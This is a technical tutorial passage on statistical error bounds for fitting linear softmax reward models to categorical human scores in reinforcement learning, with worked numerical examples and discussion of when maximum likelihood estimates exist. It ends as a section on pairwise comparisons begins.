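# Theoretical guarantees for learning a reward model from categorical human judgements with linear features

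## Category labels, linear features and what a guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, finds out by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so a common approach is to have people judge examples of the learner's behaviour and fit a *reward model* to their judgements. A reward model is a function that assigns a number to any behaviour, including behaviour nobody has judged. The fitted function will differ from the true one because the judgements are noisy and limited in number. When the setting is simple enough, statistical theory can bound the difference in advance. Here, the judgements are categories, such as a score from 0 to 3, and the reward model is linear in a known list of features.

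### A run with a score at its end

Suppose a robot clears a kitchen table. Each run, or *episode*, lasts a fixed number of steps, and its *trajectory* τ is the full record of its states and actions. At the end, a person scores the run: 0 if it went badly, 3 if the table is clear and there were no accidents, and 1 or 2 for anything in between. The score is a *category label* y, one of K categories numbered 0 to K−1, so here K = 4. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti et al., 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from one such score per episode. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano et al., 2022) covers the case K = 2, in which the person marks the run only as a success or a failure. One of its examples is a robot that folds clothes, where it is hard to score each arm movement but easy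 to see at the end whether the clothes are neatly folded.

The reward model takes as input a *feature vector* φ(τ) rather than the raw trajectory τ. This vector is a known list of d numbers, scaled so that its norm is at most 1. In the simulations of Elahi and colleagues, an agent on a grid collects three coins and then walks to a goal cell, and d is 7: the distances from the final cell to the goal and to a danger cell, two yes-or-no entries for standing on either of them, and one entry per coin. Chatterji and colleagues also allow a much longer vector, with one entry for every combination of state, action and time step. On the same grid, with 64 cells, four actions and 50 steps, this gives 12,800 entries.

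For language models, the features usually come from an internal layer of the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists the number of features for several models: 768 for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3. The theory simplifies by treating these features as fixed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) point out in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the reward model of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, could keep adjusting its features during training, whereas their theorems cover only the weights on the last layer.

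### The softmax model and the expected score

Two people may score the same run differently, and so may one person on two days, so the theory treats the label as random. The *softmax model* (or multinomial logit) gives each category i its own unknown weight vector w_i and assumes

P(y = i) = exp(w_i·φ(τ)) / Σ_j exp(w_j·φ(τ)),

where the sum runs over all K categories. The number w_i·φ(τ) is the *logit* of category i. Suppose that the robot's first feature measures how much of the table it cleared and the second how gently it moved, and that one run has φ(τ) = (0.6, 0.4). With the four weight vectors below, the calculation goes as follows.

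| Category | Weight vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.036 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.099 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.268 |
| 3 | (4, 1) | 2.8 | 16.44 | 0.597 |

The exponentials add up to 27.55, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities. The *expected score* R(τ), which serves as the reward, is the mean of the label, here 1 × 0.099 + 2 × 0.268 + 3 × 0.597 = 2.43.

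"Linear" describes the logits and not the expected score. If the features shrink by half, to (0.3, 0.2), every logit shrinks by half as well, but the expected score only falls to 2.04. At (0, 0) all four categories are equally likely and the expected score is 1.5. So the first half of the way from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.4) adds 0.54 and the second half 0.38, since the score cannot pass 3 and the curve flattens as it gets closer. (A run with all features at zero gets 1.5 whatever the weights are, which is a reason to make one of the features a constant.)

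The softmax model also ignores the order of the categories. If we swap the names of categories 1 and 3 and also swap their weight vectors, the model fits the renamed labels equally well. Order matters only in the expected score, which treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. Ordered-category models build the order into the probabilities.

With K = 2 the formula reduces to the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = (w_1 − w_0)·φ(τ), and a single weight vector is enough. The usual model of comparisons applies the same logistic function to the difference between two trajectories' rewards to give the probability that a person says one is better than the other. This is why results on comparisons, such as those of Zhu and colleagues, are relevant to category labels.

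### Fitting the weights

The *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE) is the set of weights that makes the observed labels most probable. It minimises the average of −log P(y) over the n labelled trajectories. With the weights in the table, the loss for the run above is −log 0.597 = 0.52 if the person gives it a 3, and 3.32 if they give it a 0. The average loss is a convex function of the weights, so ordinary descent methods find its minimum.

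Labels cannot determine the weights uniquely, no matter how much data there is. Adding the same vector to all four w_i multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem for comparisons, where only differences in reward are identifiable. One remedy is to fix w_0 = 0, as the table does. That leaves (K−1)d unknown weights, which is 6 for the robot and 12,288 for four categories on the features of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

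Even the remaining weights may be hard to learn if the labelled trajectories are too much alike. The *design matrix* S_n, the average of φφᵀ over these trajectories, measures how alike they are. If there is a single weight vector and v is the error in it, then vᵀS_n v is the average of (v·φ)² over the labelled trajectories. Its square root, written ‖v‖_S, is the root-mean-square error in the logit on those trajectories.

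Suppose that 99 of 100 labelled runs have φ = (0.9, 0) and one has φ = (0, 0.9). S_n then has 0.8019 and 0.0081 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An error of 1 in the first weight makes ‖v‖_S equal to 0.90, while the same error in the second weight makes it only 0.09, so a small value of ‖v‖_S can hide a large mistake about the rare kind of run. For any given trajectory the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality yields

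|v·φ(τ)| ≤ ‖v‖_S × √(φ(τ)ᵀ S_n⁻¹ φ(τ)).

The second factor is about 1 for the common kind of run and 10 for the rare kind, so the same fit has a guarantee about ten times weaker for the rare kind.

### The logit bound and the curvature constant

Labels also carry little information when the outcome is nearly certain, as Liu and colleagues note for comparisons. If a run succeeds with probability 0.99, its logit is 4.6, and at 0.995 it is 5.3. Almost every label will be a success in both cases, so it takes a great many labels to tell the two apart.

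The slope of the logistic function measures this effect. At logit z the slope is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of success, and its reciprocal is 2 + e^z + e^−z. The reciprocal is 4 at z = 0, 5.1 at z = 1, 22.1 at z = 3 and 150.4 at z = 5. The *curvature constant* κ is the largest value of this reciprocal over all trajectories and weights that the assumptions allow. Zhu and colleagues use the smallest slope instead, γ = 1/κ. Chatterji and colleagues write that κ ≤ exp(B), where B is their bound on the length of the weight vector. This cannot be quite right, since κ is at least 4 and exp(1) is 2.7. The inequality κ ≤ 4 exp(B) does hold for every B, so the error affects a constant but not how the bound grows.

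With K categories, the single slope becomes a matrix with p_i(1 − p_i) on its diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere, where p_i is the probability of category i. The slope is zero in the direction that shifts all logits equally, which drops out for the reason given above. In every direction orthogonal to this one, the slope is at least the smallest category probability. If no logit exceeds s in absolute value, that probability is at least e^(−2s)/K, because its numerator is at least e^(−s) and each of the K terms in the denominator is at most e^s. So κ is at most K e^(2s), which is again exponential in the logit bound.

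Such a bound can be stated in two ways that are easy to confuse. The *logit bound* s limits the size of each logit, while the *norm bound* B limits the length of the whole parameter vector. In the table, the longest weight vector is (4, 1), with length 4.1, and features have length at most 1, so s = 4.1 is large enough. The four vectors joined into one have length 5.2, so B must be at least 5.2. Elahi and colleagues make the stricter assumption that each w_i has length at most B/K, which requires B to be at least 16.5 for the same weights. Their bounds contain exponentials of B, so this increase changes them greatly.

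### Concentration, and why fitted weights need more of it

A guarantee also needs a way to control chance. The basic tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, gives with explicit constants. If n independent random numbers all lie between a and b and have the same mean, then with probability at least 1 − δ their average is within

(b − a) √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

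of that mean. Let 200 people independently score one and the same run from 0 to 3, and take δ = 0.05. The margin is 3 × √(3.69/400) = 0.29, so the average score lies within 0.29 of the expected score with probability at least 95%. With 800 people the margin is 0.14: four times the data halves the error. A margin of 0.1 takes 1,660 labels.

Those 1,660 labels would be for a single run. A linear model avoids starting afresh with each new run, because a label on one trajectory also gives information about others with similar features. But the model then depends on all the labels at once, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies so simply. For weights fixed in advance, the average loss over the data is an average of independent terms, as the inequality requires. The fitted weights are chosen to make the loss on these very labels small, so each term depends on every label in the dataset. Sutherland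 calls using the inequality here tempting and wrong. Elahi and colleagues do this in the proof of their bound on the weight error, where they apply Hoeffding's inequality to the loss of the fitted weights as if those weights had been chosen beforehand.

The standard solution is *uniform convergence*, a bound that holds for all candidate weights at once, including whichever ones the fit returns. If there are 1,000 candidates and each has a 5% chance of a misleading loss, up to 50 may have misleading losses on average, and the fitting procedure may well choose one of them. Limiting each candidate's failure probability to δ/1,000 keeps the total chance of any failure at or below δ, by the union bound. This changes log(2/δ) to log(2,000/δ), which widens the margin by a factor of only 1.7 when δ is 5%.

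The weights are continuous, so the proof covers their possible values with a grid fine enough that every weight vector is close to a grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so its logarithm grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The lecture slides *Uniform Convergence*, which accompany the textbook *Mathematical Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms*, give this logarithm as of order d log(1/ε) for d parameters and grid spacing ε. The bounds depend on d through this logarithm. The softmax model has (K−1)d parameters, so its bounds also depend on K.

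Zhu and colleagues avoid the union bound, which saves logarithmic factors. The true weights are unknown but fixed in advance, so concentration applies to the gradient of the loss at that one point. The gradient there must be small, and the curvature of the loss then keeps the minimum close to the true weights. A flatter loss allows the minimum to be further away, which is why κ appears in the result.

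### Weights, policies and regret

Papers on this subject bound different quantities, and it is easy to read one bound as though it were another.

Zhu and colleagues bound the error in weights fitted to a fixed dataset of comparisons. Their design matrix S averages over the differences between the feature vectors of the two options. If S is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error ‖ŵ − w*‖_S between fitted and true weights is at most a constant times κ √((d + log(1/δ))/n). This bound limits the error on data like those already collected.

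The aim, though, is usually to choose a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. A guarantee of policy quality limits the loss of a policy chosen from fixed data, meaning how far its expected reward falls below that of the best policy. A small weight error in the sense above does not ensure a small loss. Maximising the fitted reward tends to select trajectories whose reward the model overestimates, and the worst overestimates are likely where the data are thin. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an average loss of at least 0.1, however large n is. A cautious policy, which maximises a lower confidence limit on the reward, has a loss of order 1/√n on the same problem.

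In online learning there is no fixed dataset. The learner chooses a policy, runs an episode, receives a label and chooses again. The measure of success is the *regret* over N episodes,

Regret(N) = Σ_t (V* − V_t),

where V* is the expected reward of the best policy and V_t that of the policy in episode t. Regret of 20√N would mean a total loss of 2,000 over 10,000 episodes, or 0.2 per episode, and of 20,000 over a million episodes, or 0.02 per episode. Any regret that grows more slowly than N has this property that the average loss goes to zero. It also yields a good policy: if one picks one of the N policies at random, its expected loss is Regret(N)/N.

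Low regret does not guarantee accurate estimates of all the weights. A learner that soon settles on the best kind of trajectory can have low regret without ever learning how people would score the others. The proofs also differ, because the trajectory in each episode depends on earlier labels, so the data lack the independence that Hoeffding's inequality requires. Chatterji and colleagues and Elahi and colleagues therefore use concentration results for dependent sequences. Both also increase the estimated reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty, called an *exploration bonus*, whereas the cautious policy for fixed data subtracts such an amount.

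### From an error bound to a number of labels

A bound on the error turns directly into a *sample complexity*, the number of labels that is enough to bring the error below a chosen level ε. If the error is at most c√(d/n), it is below ε as soon as

n ≥ c² d/ε².

With c = 1, ten features and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 labels. Twenty features need 2,000, and ten features with ε halved to 0.05 need 4,000. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's 4,096 features would need about 410,000 at ε = 0.1. For Zhu and colleagues' weight error, ε is a typical error in a logit and c contains κ, so the number of labels is multiplied by κ². Raising the limit on the logits from 1 to 5 increases κ from 5.1 to 150.4 and the sufficient number of labels by a factor of roughly 875.

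These numbers of labels are sufficient, but fewer may be enough. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for policy quality. In the worst case, no method that learns from n comparisons can lose less than order √(d/n), so the sample complexity for that goal must grow with d/ε². Their lower bound does not contain κ, so it leaves open whether the exponential factor is unavoidable when judges are confident or comes from the method of proof.

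## A fixed set of labelled trajectories: how the error depends on features, categories and labels

In the simplest way to collect category labels, the n trajectories exist before judging starts, and a person gives each of them one label. Given the trajectories, the labels are independent and follow the softmax model with true weights w*_0 to w*_(K−1). Maximum likelihood returns fitted weights ŵ_0 to ŵ_(K−1). Four short steps bound the distance between the fitted and true weights. The steps use standard tools, but the derivation and its numbers are original calculations, not a published theorem. The nearest published result is the lemma on comparisons by Zhu and colleagues, which has the same structure.

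### Removing the common shift

Adding the same vector to every w_i changes no probability, so the distance between fitted and true weights is not well defined until a constraint picks one version of each. Tan and Bellec (2023), in *Multinomial Logistic Regression*, set the weights of one reference category to zero, as the previous section did, so that the other vectors describe log-odds against it. The alternative is to subtract the average weight vector from each w_i, which makes the K vectors sum to zero. Molstad and Rothman (2020), in *A likelihood-based approach for multivariate categorical response regression in high dimensions*, show that this version has the smallest norm of all the equivalent versions, where the norm is the sum over features of the length of each feature's vector of K weights. A fit that penalises this norm therefore gives the sum-to-zero version without a separate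 constraint.

The choice affects the bounds. The table-clearing robot had weights (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 1), whose average is (1.75, 1). Subtracting it leaves (−1.75, −1), (−0.75, 0), (0.25, 1) and (2.25, 0), which give the same probabilities as before for every run. The longest vector has length 2.25 instead of 4.1, so a logit bound of s = 2.25 is enough. The bound K e^(2s) on the curvature constant drops from about 15,000 to 360.

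A constraint is also necessary for the algebra. For a trajectory with category probabilities p_0 to p_(K−1), let u_i be a change in the logit of category i. The second derivative of the loss in the direction u is

uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)u = Σ_(i<j) p_i p_j (u_i − u_j)².

Only differences between categories appear on the right, so the matrix is singular for every trajectory, and averaging over more trajectories does not help. A proof that inverts a matrix built from category differences must impose the constraint first. (Zhu and colleagues also require a sum of zero, but over the d entries of their single weight vector. That settles the matter when each action has a feature of its own. With general features the undetermined directions are those orthogonal to every feature difference in the data, and a zero sum need not exclude them.)

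### Curvature, gradient and the weight bound

Let the u_i sum to zero. The expression above is the variance of u_i when category i has probability p_i, and a variance is the smallest value of Σ p_i(u_i − c)² over all constants c. Replacing each p_i by the smallest one, p_min, gives

Σ p_i(u_i − c)² ≥ p_min Σ (u_i − c)² ≥ p_min Σ u_i²,

where the last step holds because the u_i have mean zero. This proves the limit that the previous section stated: the curvature is at least p_min, and so at least e^(−2s)/K. With a reference category in place of the zero sum, the guarantee is weaker: when all categories are equally likely, the smallest curvature is 1/K² instead of 1/K. The weak direction is the one that raises all the other categories equally against the reference.

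The next ingredient is the gradient of the average loss at the true weights. For trajectory t and category i, the residual is p_i − 1 if the person chose category i and p_i otherwise. The gradient with respect to w_i is the average of residual times φ_t. Each residual has mean zero, and the K squared residuals of one trajectory add up to 1 − Σ p_i² on average, which is at most 1 − 1/K. Write g_i for the gradient with respect to w_i, and measure the whole gradient by g² = Σ_i g_iᵀ S_n⁻¹ g_i, the norm that matches the design matrix. When we expand the square, the products between different trajectories average to zero because the labels are independent, and what remains is

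E[g²] ≤ (1 − 1/K)/n × (average of φᵀS_n⁻¹φ over the data) = (1 − 1/K) d/n ≤ d/n.

The average in the middle equals d because it is the trace of S_n⁻¹S_n. No factor of K appears because the variances of one label's K residuals sum to less than 1. The step relies on fixed trajectories. If earlier labels influence later trajectories, as in online learning, S_n⁻¹ depends on the labels and the products no longer cancel.

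Now let D_i = ŵ_i − w*_i, and let ‖D‖_S² be the sum of D_iᵀS_n D_i over the categories. This is the average, over the labelled trajectories, of the K squared logit errors added together. The fitted weights have a loss L no higher than that of the true weights, while the loss curves upward by at least m = e^(−2s)/K, so

0 ≥ L(ŵ) − L(w*) ≥ −g‖D‖_S + (m/2)‖D‖_S².

Dividing by ‖D‖_S gives ‖D‖_S ≤ 2g/m. On average, therefore,

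**‖D‖_S ≤ 2K e^(2s) √(d/n).**

The fit must stay within the logit bound for this to hold, because the curvature has a lower limit only there.

McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of many independent variables, can turn the average into a guarantee with probability 1 − δ. Changing a single label moves g by at most √2/n times √(φᵀS_n⁻¹φ), and the squares of these limits add up to 2d/n. The inequality then replaces √(d/n) with √(d/n) + √(d log(1/δ)/n), which is loose for large d. Talagrand's inequality for convex functions replaces the second term with a constant times √(log(1/δ)/n), giving the form √((d + log(1/δ))/n) that Zhu and colleagues have for comparisons.

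With K = 4, d = 7, n = 6,000 and s = 0.25, all four categories are fairly likely for every trajectory. The average bound is 8 × 1.65 × 0.034 = 0.45, and McDiarmid's inequality raises it to 1.23 for 95% confidence. At s = 2.25, the value for the robot, the average bound would be 25, which is useless because no true logit exceeds 2.25. Reducing that bound to 0.45 would take about 18 million labels.

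Some of this is slack in the argument. Comparing gradients instead of losses removes the factor 2, because a convex loss satisfies m‖D‖_S² ≤ g‖D‖_S at its constrained minimum. Keeping the factor 1 − 1/K as well brings the bound down to

e^(2s) √(K(K−1)d/n),

or 0.195 in the example. At s = 0 this is exactly the large-sample error of the MLE, so the growth with K is real and not a weakness of the proof. Each category receives only about n/K labels, and its logits are correspondingly uncertain. The factor e^(2s) is more doubtful.

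### The same fit measured three ways

The weights of a reward model matter only for predicting the score. Tan and Bellec recall that, in large samples, weights fitted by maximum likelihood are approximately normal around the true weights, with covariance equal to 1/n times the inverse of the *Fisher information* (the expected curvature of the loss). One can calculate any measure of error from this distribution.

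One such measure is the *log-loss excess*, the amount by which the expected loss −log P(y) on a new trajectory exceeds its value under the true weights. Its large-sample mean is (K−1)d/(2n), which is half the number of free weights divided by n. This mean grows in proportion to K−1, whether or not the category probabilities vary across trajectories.

The expected score behaves differently. Small logit errors u_i change it by Σ p_i(i − R)u_i. Suppose that the category probabilities vary little over the data. The covariance of the logit errors at a trajectory is then φᵀS_n⁻¹φ/n times the inverse of diag(p) − ppᵀ on vectors that sum to zero. The coefficients p_i(i − R) are that same matrix applied to the scores 0, 1, …, K−1, so the inverse cancels and the variance of the fitted score is Var(y) φᵀS_n⁻¹φ/n. Averaged over the data, this gives a typical error of

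**√(Var(y) d/n).**

Ordinary least-squares regression of the label on the features has the same error. The softmax model fits (K−1)d weights, but in this case the score depends on only d combinations of them.

The following calculations are for d = 7, n = 6,000 and labels that are close to uniform over the K categories.

| K | Weight error ‖D‖_S | Log-loss excess | Error of expected score | Share of the score range |
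|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.0006 | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.0018 | 0.038 | 1.3% |
| 11 | 0.358 | 0.0058 | 0.108 | 1.1% |

Moving from a success-or-failure label to a scale from 0 to 10 increases the weight error more than sevenfold, but the score error falls slightly as a share of the range. This share falls because uniform labels on a long scale are less spread out, relative to the range, than labels at its two ends. If judges used only the lowest and highest categories, equally often, Var(y) would be (K−1)²/4 and the share would be 1.7% for every K, the largest possible share under the assumption of nearly constant probabilities.

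So for K = 4 the score error is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 3. Multiplying the weight bound of 0.45 by 0.56, the largest effect that logits can have on the score at uniform probabilities, would give 0.25. Bounds on the score are loose in their dependence on K mostly because this conversion allows for the worst weight error in the worst direction.

If the probabilities vary strongly between trajectories, the cancellation is incomplete and the score can depend on more than d combinations of the weights. By a Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the large-sample error is then at most √(V(K−1)d/n), where V is the largest label variance on any trajectory. With V = 1.25, the variance of a uniform label on four levels, the example gives 0.066. Beyond the effect of the label's own spread, using categories therefore increases the error by a factor of at most √(K−1), and does not increase it in favourable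 data.

### When a maximum likelihood estimate exists

The large-sample formulas assume that the likelihood has a maximum, but it may not. With two categories, suppose some weight vector gives a positive logit to every success and a negative one to every failure. Scaling up that vector always makes the observed labels more probable, so no finite weights maximise the likelihood. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) states that the MLE exists if and only if no hyperplane separates the successes from the failures.

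The same can happen with K categories if some set of weight vectors ranks the observed category first on every trajectory. It also happens if the features include a constant and nobody uses category 3, because lowering the constant's weight for that category always improves the fit. A category with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 labels. For such cases, Molstad and Rothman suggest a stronger penalty that also applies to the constant's weights, so that a minimum exists even when some combinations of categories never occur. The bound derived above avoids the problem by keeping the fit within the logit bound.

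Separation is more likely when there are many features, which offer more hyperplanes to choose from, and when judges are confident, so that their labels nearly always agree with the sign of the true logit. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, analyse Gaussian features when d and n grow together at a fixed ratio. For each signal strength, the probability that the MLE exists approaches 1 if d/n is below a critical value and 0 if it is above. The critical value is 1/2 when there is no signal and falls as the signal gets stronger. At a given signal strength, correlations between the features do not change it.

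Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, answer the question for finite n. Their features are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, so the length of the true weight vector is also the standard deviation of the logit. In their bounds, b is the larger of this length and e ≈ 2.72. If n is at least a constant times b(d + t), then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) the MLE exists and its log-loss excess is at most a constant times (d + t)/n. If n is below a smaller constant times b(d + t), and d is at least 70 and t at least 1, the MLE exists with probability at most 1 − e^(−t). Up to unspecified constants, the number of labels needed for the MLE to exist is therefore also enough for it to reach its classical accuracy.

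This bears on the exponential factor in the weight bound, because for Gaussian features b enters only linearly, and only in the requirement on n. Informally, a label is informative mainly when its logit is within about 1 of zero. If the logits are Gaussian with standard deviation b, a fraction of roughly 0.8/b lies in that range, so about n/b of the n labels are informative. The trajectory with the most extreme logit has the smallest slope and so determines κ, but the other trajectories still supply enough curvature. Earlier proofs required n to grow faster with b. According to the survey in the same paper, one needed n to be of order e^(cb) d for some constant c, and a later one by Ostrovskii and Bach needed order b⁸d, up to logarithmic factors.

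The exponential dependence can return with other features. Suppose every feature is +1 or −1 at random and only the first one matters, with weight 5. Every logit is then +5 or −5, so none is near zero. Each label has probability 0.0067 of disagreeing with the sign of its logit, so there is a 51% chance that 100 labels all agree, in which case the first feature separates the data perfectly. The number of labels needed to see one disagreement grows like e^b. If the same total weight were spread over many such features, the logits would be almost Gaussian. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada prove more generally that, for features with independent +1 and −1 entries, the MLE may behave as in the Gaussian case only up to a constant signal strength, or up to one of order √d, depending on the direction of the true weights. They also note that an exponential dependence on the norm is unavoidable if one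 assumes only light tails for the features, even when the logistic model is correct.

Reward models often include yes-or-no features, such as the goal and danger flags in the grid world of Elahi and colleagues, so the less favourable case is not unusual. A bound that assumes only that features have length at most 1 must cover this case. The exponential factor in κ is therefore necessary for some data and far too large for other data, and the logit bound s alone does not determine which applies.

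### How many labels the classical formulas need

Even when the MLE exists, its textbook error bars can be badly wrong. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated two-category data with n = 4,000 and d = 800, which meets the common rule of thumb of five observations per feature. The true logits had a standard deviation of 2.24. The fitted weights were centred on values about 1.5 times as large as the true ones. For features with no effect, the fitted weights had a standard deviation of 4.75, while the classical formula predicts 2.66. A test that should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it 10.8% of the time, and at the 0.1% level it rejected about six times as often as it should.

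This inflation makes a reward model overconfident. A run with a true logit of 1 succeeds with probability 0.73, but if the logit is multiplied by 1.5, the model would predict 0.82. The inflation alone does not reverse the order of two runs, but it can change the order of two policies, because a policy's expected reward averages these probabilities over many runs and the inflation shifts some more than others. A reward model with 4,096 features, like the one for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, reaches the same ratio of five labels per feature at about 20,500 labels.

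Having three categories makes no qualitative difference. Tan and Bellec drew 1,000 datasets for each of several combinations of n and d. The classical 95% confidence set for a feature with no effect contained the truth in roughly 30% of cases, which corresponds to standard errors about 2.9 times too small. Their own confidence sets, based on a theory in which d and n grow in proportion, contained the truth about 95% of the time. The theory assumes Gaussian features and a fixed number of categories, and it covers only features with no effect. It can be used to test whether a feature matters, but it does not bound the error of the expected score.

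According to earlier work that Sur and Candès summarise, the classical normal approximation for the weights is valid if d²/n goes to zero. The chi-square approximation for *likelihood ratios*, which compare how probable two sets of weights make the data, requires only that d^(3/2)/n goes to zero. With d = 7 and n = 6,000, d²/n is 0.008 and d^(3/2)/n is 0.003, so the large-sample calculations above should be close for reasonably well-behaved features. With 4,096 features, d² is nearly 17 million and d^(3/2) is 262,144, and few datasets of human labels are much larger than even the smaller number.

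### Finite-sample bounds for K categories

The sharpest results on existence cover two categories, but there are explicit bounds for any K. Chen and Biros (2024), in *FIRAL*, bound the log-loss excess of the softmax MLE from both sides. They allow the labelled trajectories to come from one distribution, q, and the trajectories on which the model must perform to come from another, p. Let H_q and H_p be the Fisher information under each. Once n is large enough, the expected log-loss excess lies between two multiples of

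trace(H_q⁻¹H_p)/n.

The trace is the *Fisher information ratio*. When the two distributions coincide, it equals (K−1)d, which recovers the order of the classical formula. The multiple in the lower bound contains the factor (e^(−α) + α − 1)/α², and the multiple in the upper bound contains (e^α − α − 1)/α², where α shrinks like 1/√n. Both factors approach 1/2 as n grows, but the theorem leaves other constants unspecified.

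The ratio also measures the effect of a mismatch in coverage. In the earlier example, 99 labelled runs were of a common kind and one was of a rare kind. If the robot's later runs are split evenly between the two kinds, and all runs have similar category probabilities, the trace is 50.5(K−1) instead of 2(K−1), so reaching the same log-loss excess takes about 25 times as many labels. *Extensions of the regret-minimization algorithm for optimal design* (2025), which uses bounds of the same type, reports a strong correlation between the actual log-loss excess and a related trace criterion on synthetic Gaussian data.

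In Chen and Biros, the curvature enters through the requirement on n. Apart from a logarithmic condition, n must exceed a constant times σρ(K−1)d, plus a smaller term for the confidence level. Here σ bounds how much larger H_p is than H_q, and ρ bounds how much larger the second-moment matrix of the features is than H_p. So ρ is similar to κ, but it averages over trajectories, while κ is set by the worst one. They use a reference category, so ρ is at least K² for uniform labels, by the calculation above, and it can grow exponentially with the logits. As in the two-category theorem, a small slope mainly increases the n needed to reach the good rate, and beyond that n it no longer multiplies the leading term.

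The theorem bounds an average over all possible labels and takes the MLE to be the unrestricted minimiser of the loss. But at every finite n there is a small probability that the labels are perfectly separable, in which case no minimiser exists and the average is undefined. The bound therefore makes sense only if we exclude those datasets or apply it to a fit with bounded weights.

In *Multiclass classification by sparse multinomial logistic regression*, Abramovich, Grinshtein and Levy (2020) instead predict the category they estimate to be most probable for each point, and measure how much more often this prediction is wrong than the best possible one. Without assuming that some features are irrelevant, they show that this excess error is of order √(d(K−1)/n), and they prove a lower bound of the same order for every classification method. For K = 4, d = 7 and n = 6,000, the expression is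 0.059, which must be multiplied by an unknown constant. The bound improves if the most probable category usually leads the second by a clear margin.

The upper bound has a hidden dependence on K. It assumes that every category has probability above some δ₀ at every point, and its constant depends on δ₀. Since the K probabilities add up to 1, K must be smaller than 1/δ₀. The paper describes what happens as K grows while δ₀ stays away from zero, but this is impossible once K reaches 1/δ₀. The problem is harmless for a scale with a handful of levels. For long scales, the constant must get worse as K grows, and the theorem establishes the rate √(K−1) only for the lower bound.

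The sparse case is interesting for long feature vectors. If only d_0 of the d features matter, and nobody knows which, the excess is of order

√((d_0(K−1) + d_0 log(ed/d_0))/n).

The second term comes from having to find the relevant features, and it dominates as long as K is at most 2 + log(d/d_0). For the vector of 12,800 state-action-time entries from the previous section, with seven relevant ones, this limit is 9.5. With up to nine categories, the error bound would then be of the same order as with two. The guarantee is for a penalised fit that searches over all subsets of features, which is impossible at this size, but Abramovich and colleagues show that a suitable convex penalty achieves the same order.

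These results concern log-loss and classification and do not translate directly into the loss of a policy. Zhu and colleagues' lower bound of order √(d/n) for policies chosen from comparisons contains no K. The score calculation above suggests a similar rate for category labels when probabilities vary little.

### Confidence sets from likelihood ratios

Choosing a policy cautiously from fixed data requires a confidence set for the weights. The weight bound provides one, an ellipsoid around ŵ whose size contains e^(2s). Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, construct another for two categories that needs neither a logit bound nor an existing MLE. For any candidate w, let Λ(w) be the highest log-likelihood that any weights can approach, minus the log-likelihood of w. Even when the data are separable this number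 is finite. The confidence set contains every w with

Λ(w) ≤ d log(en/d) + log(1/δ),

and for all fixed features and all true weights it contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as n is at least d.

The proof bounds the average of exp(Λ(w*)) over the possible labels. This average is a sum over all 2^n ways to label the data, where each term is the true probability of a labelling times the ratio of its highest possible probability to its true one. The true probabilities cancel, which leaves the sum over all labellings of the highest probability that any weights can give them. This sum does not depend on w*. Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy use a count of the regions into which hyperplanes divide the space of weights to show that the sum is at most (en/d)^d. Markov's inequality then gives the threshold. The cancellation also works for K categories, but the bound on the sum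 is specific to two.

For d = 7, n = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 57.3. Under classical theory, where 2Λ(w*) follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, it would be 7.0, so the unconditional guarantee requires a considerably larger set. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because when d is at least 3 there are features and true weights for which Λ(w*) reaches the order d log(en/d) + log(1/δ). The construction uses the powers 1, t, t² and so on of a single measurement t as features, which is an ordinary way to model a curved effect. For Gaussian features, the factor log(en/d) disappears and the order is d + log(1/δ), whatever the true weights, once n is at least d + log(1/δ).

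The chi-square approximation needs more data than this. The same paper shows that, with Gaussian features and no signal, the approximation holds when d^(3/2)/n goes to zero and fails otherwise, which confirms that the older condition was right. When d/n is fixed, the approximation fails, but the bound of order d + log(1/δ) still holds.

The new set is generally not an ellipsoid. Where the logits are large, the likelihood is almost flat, so the set extends far, in the extreme case along a cone of separating directions. Minimising and maximising a new trajectory's logit over the set gives the range of rewards that the data allow for it. Both problems are convex because the log-likelihood is concave. The range may be unbounded for a trajectory unlike any of the labelled ones.

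## Comparisons and rankings on fixed data: the bounds of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

A person can pick the better of two runs instead of scoring one. Zhu and colleagues analyse such judgements mainly for language models, where the items are answers to a prompt, and extend the results to whole trajectories. An item a has reward w·φ(a), where w is a single vector of d weights with Euclidean length at most B.

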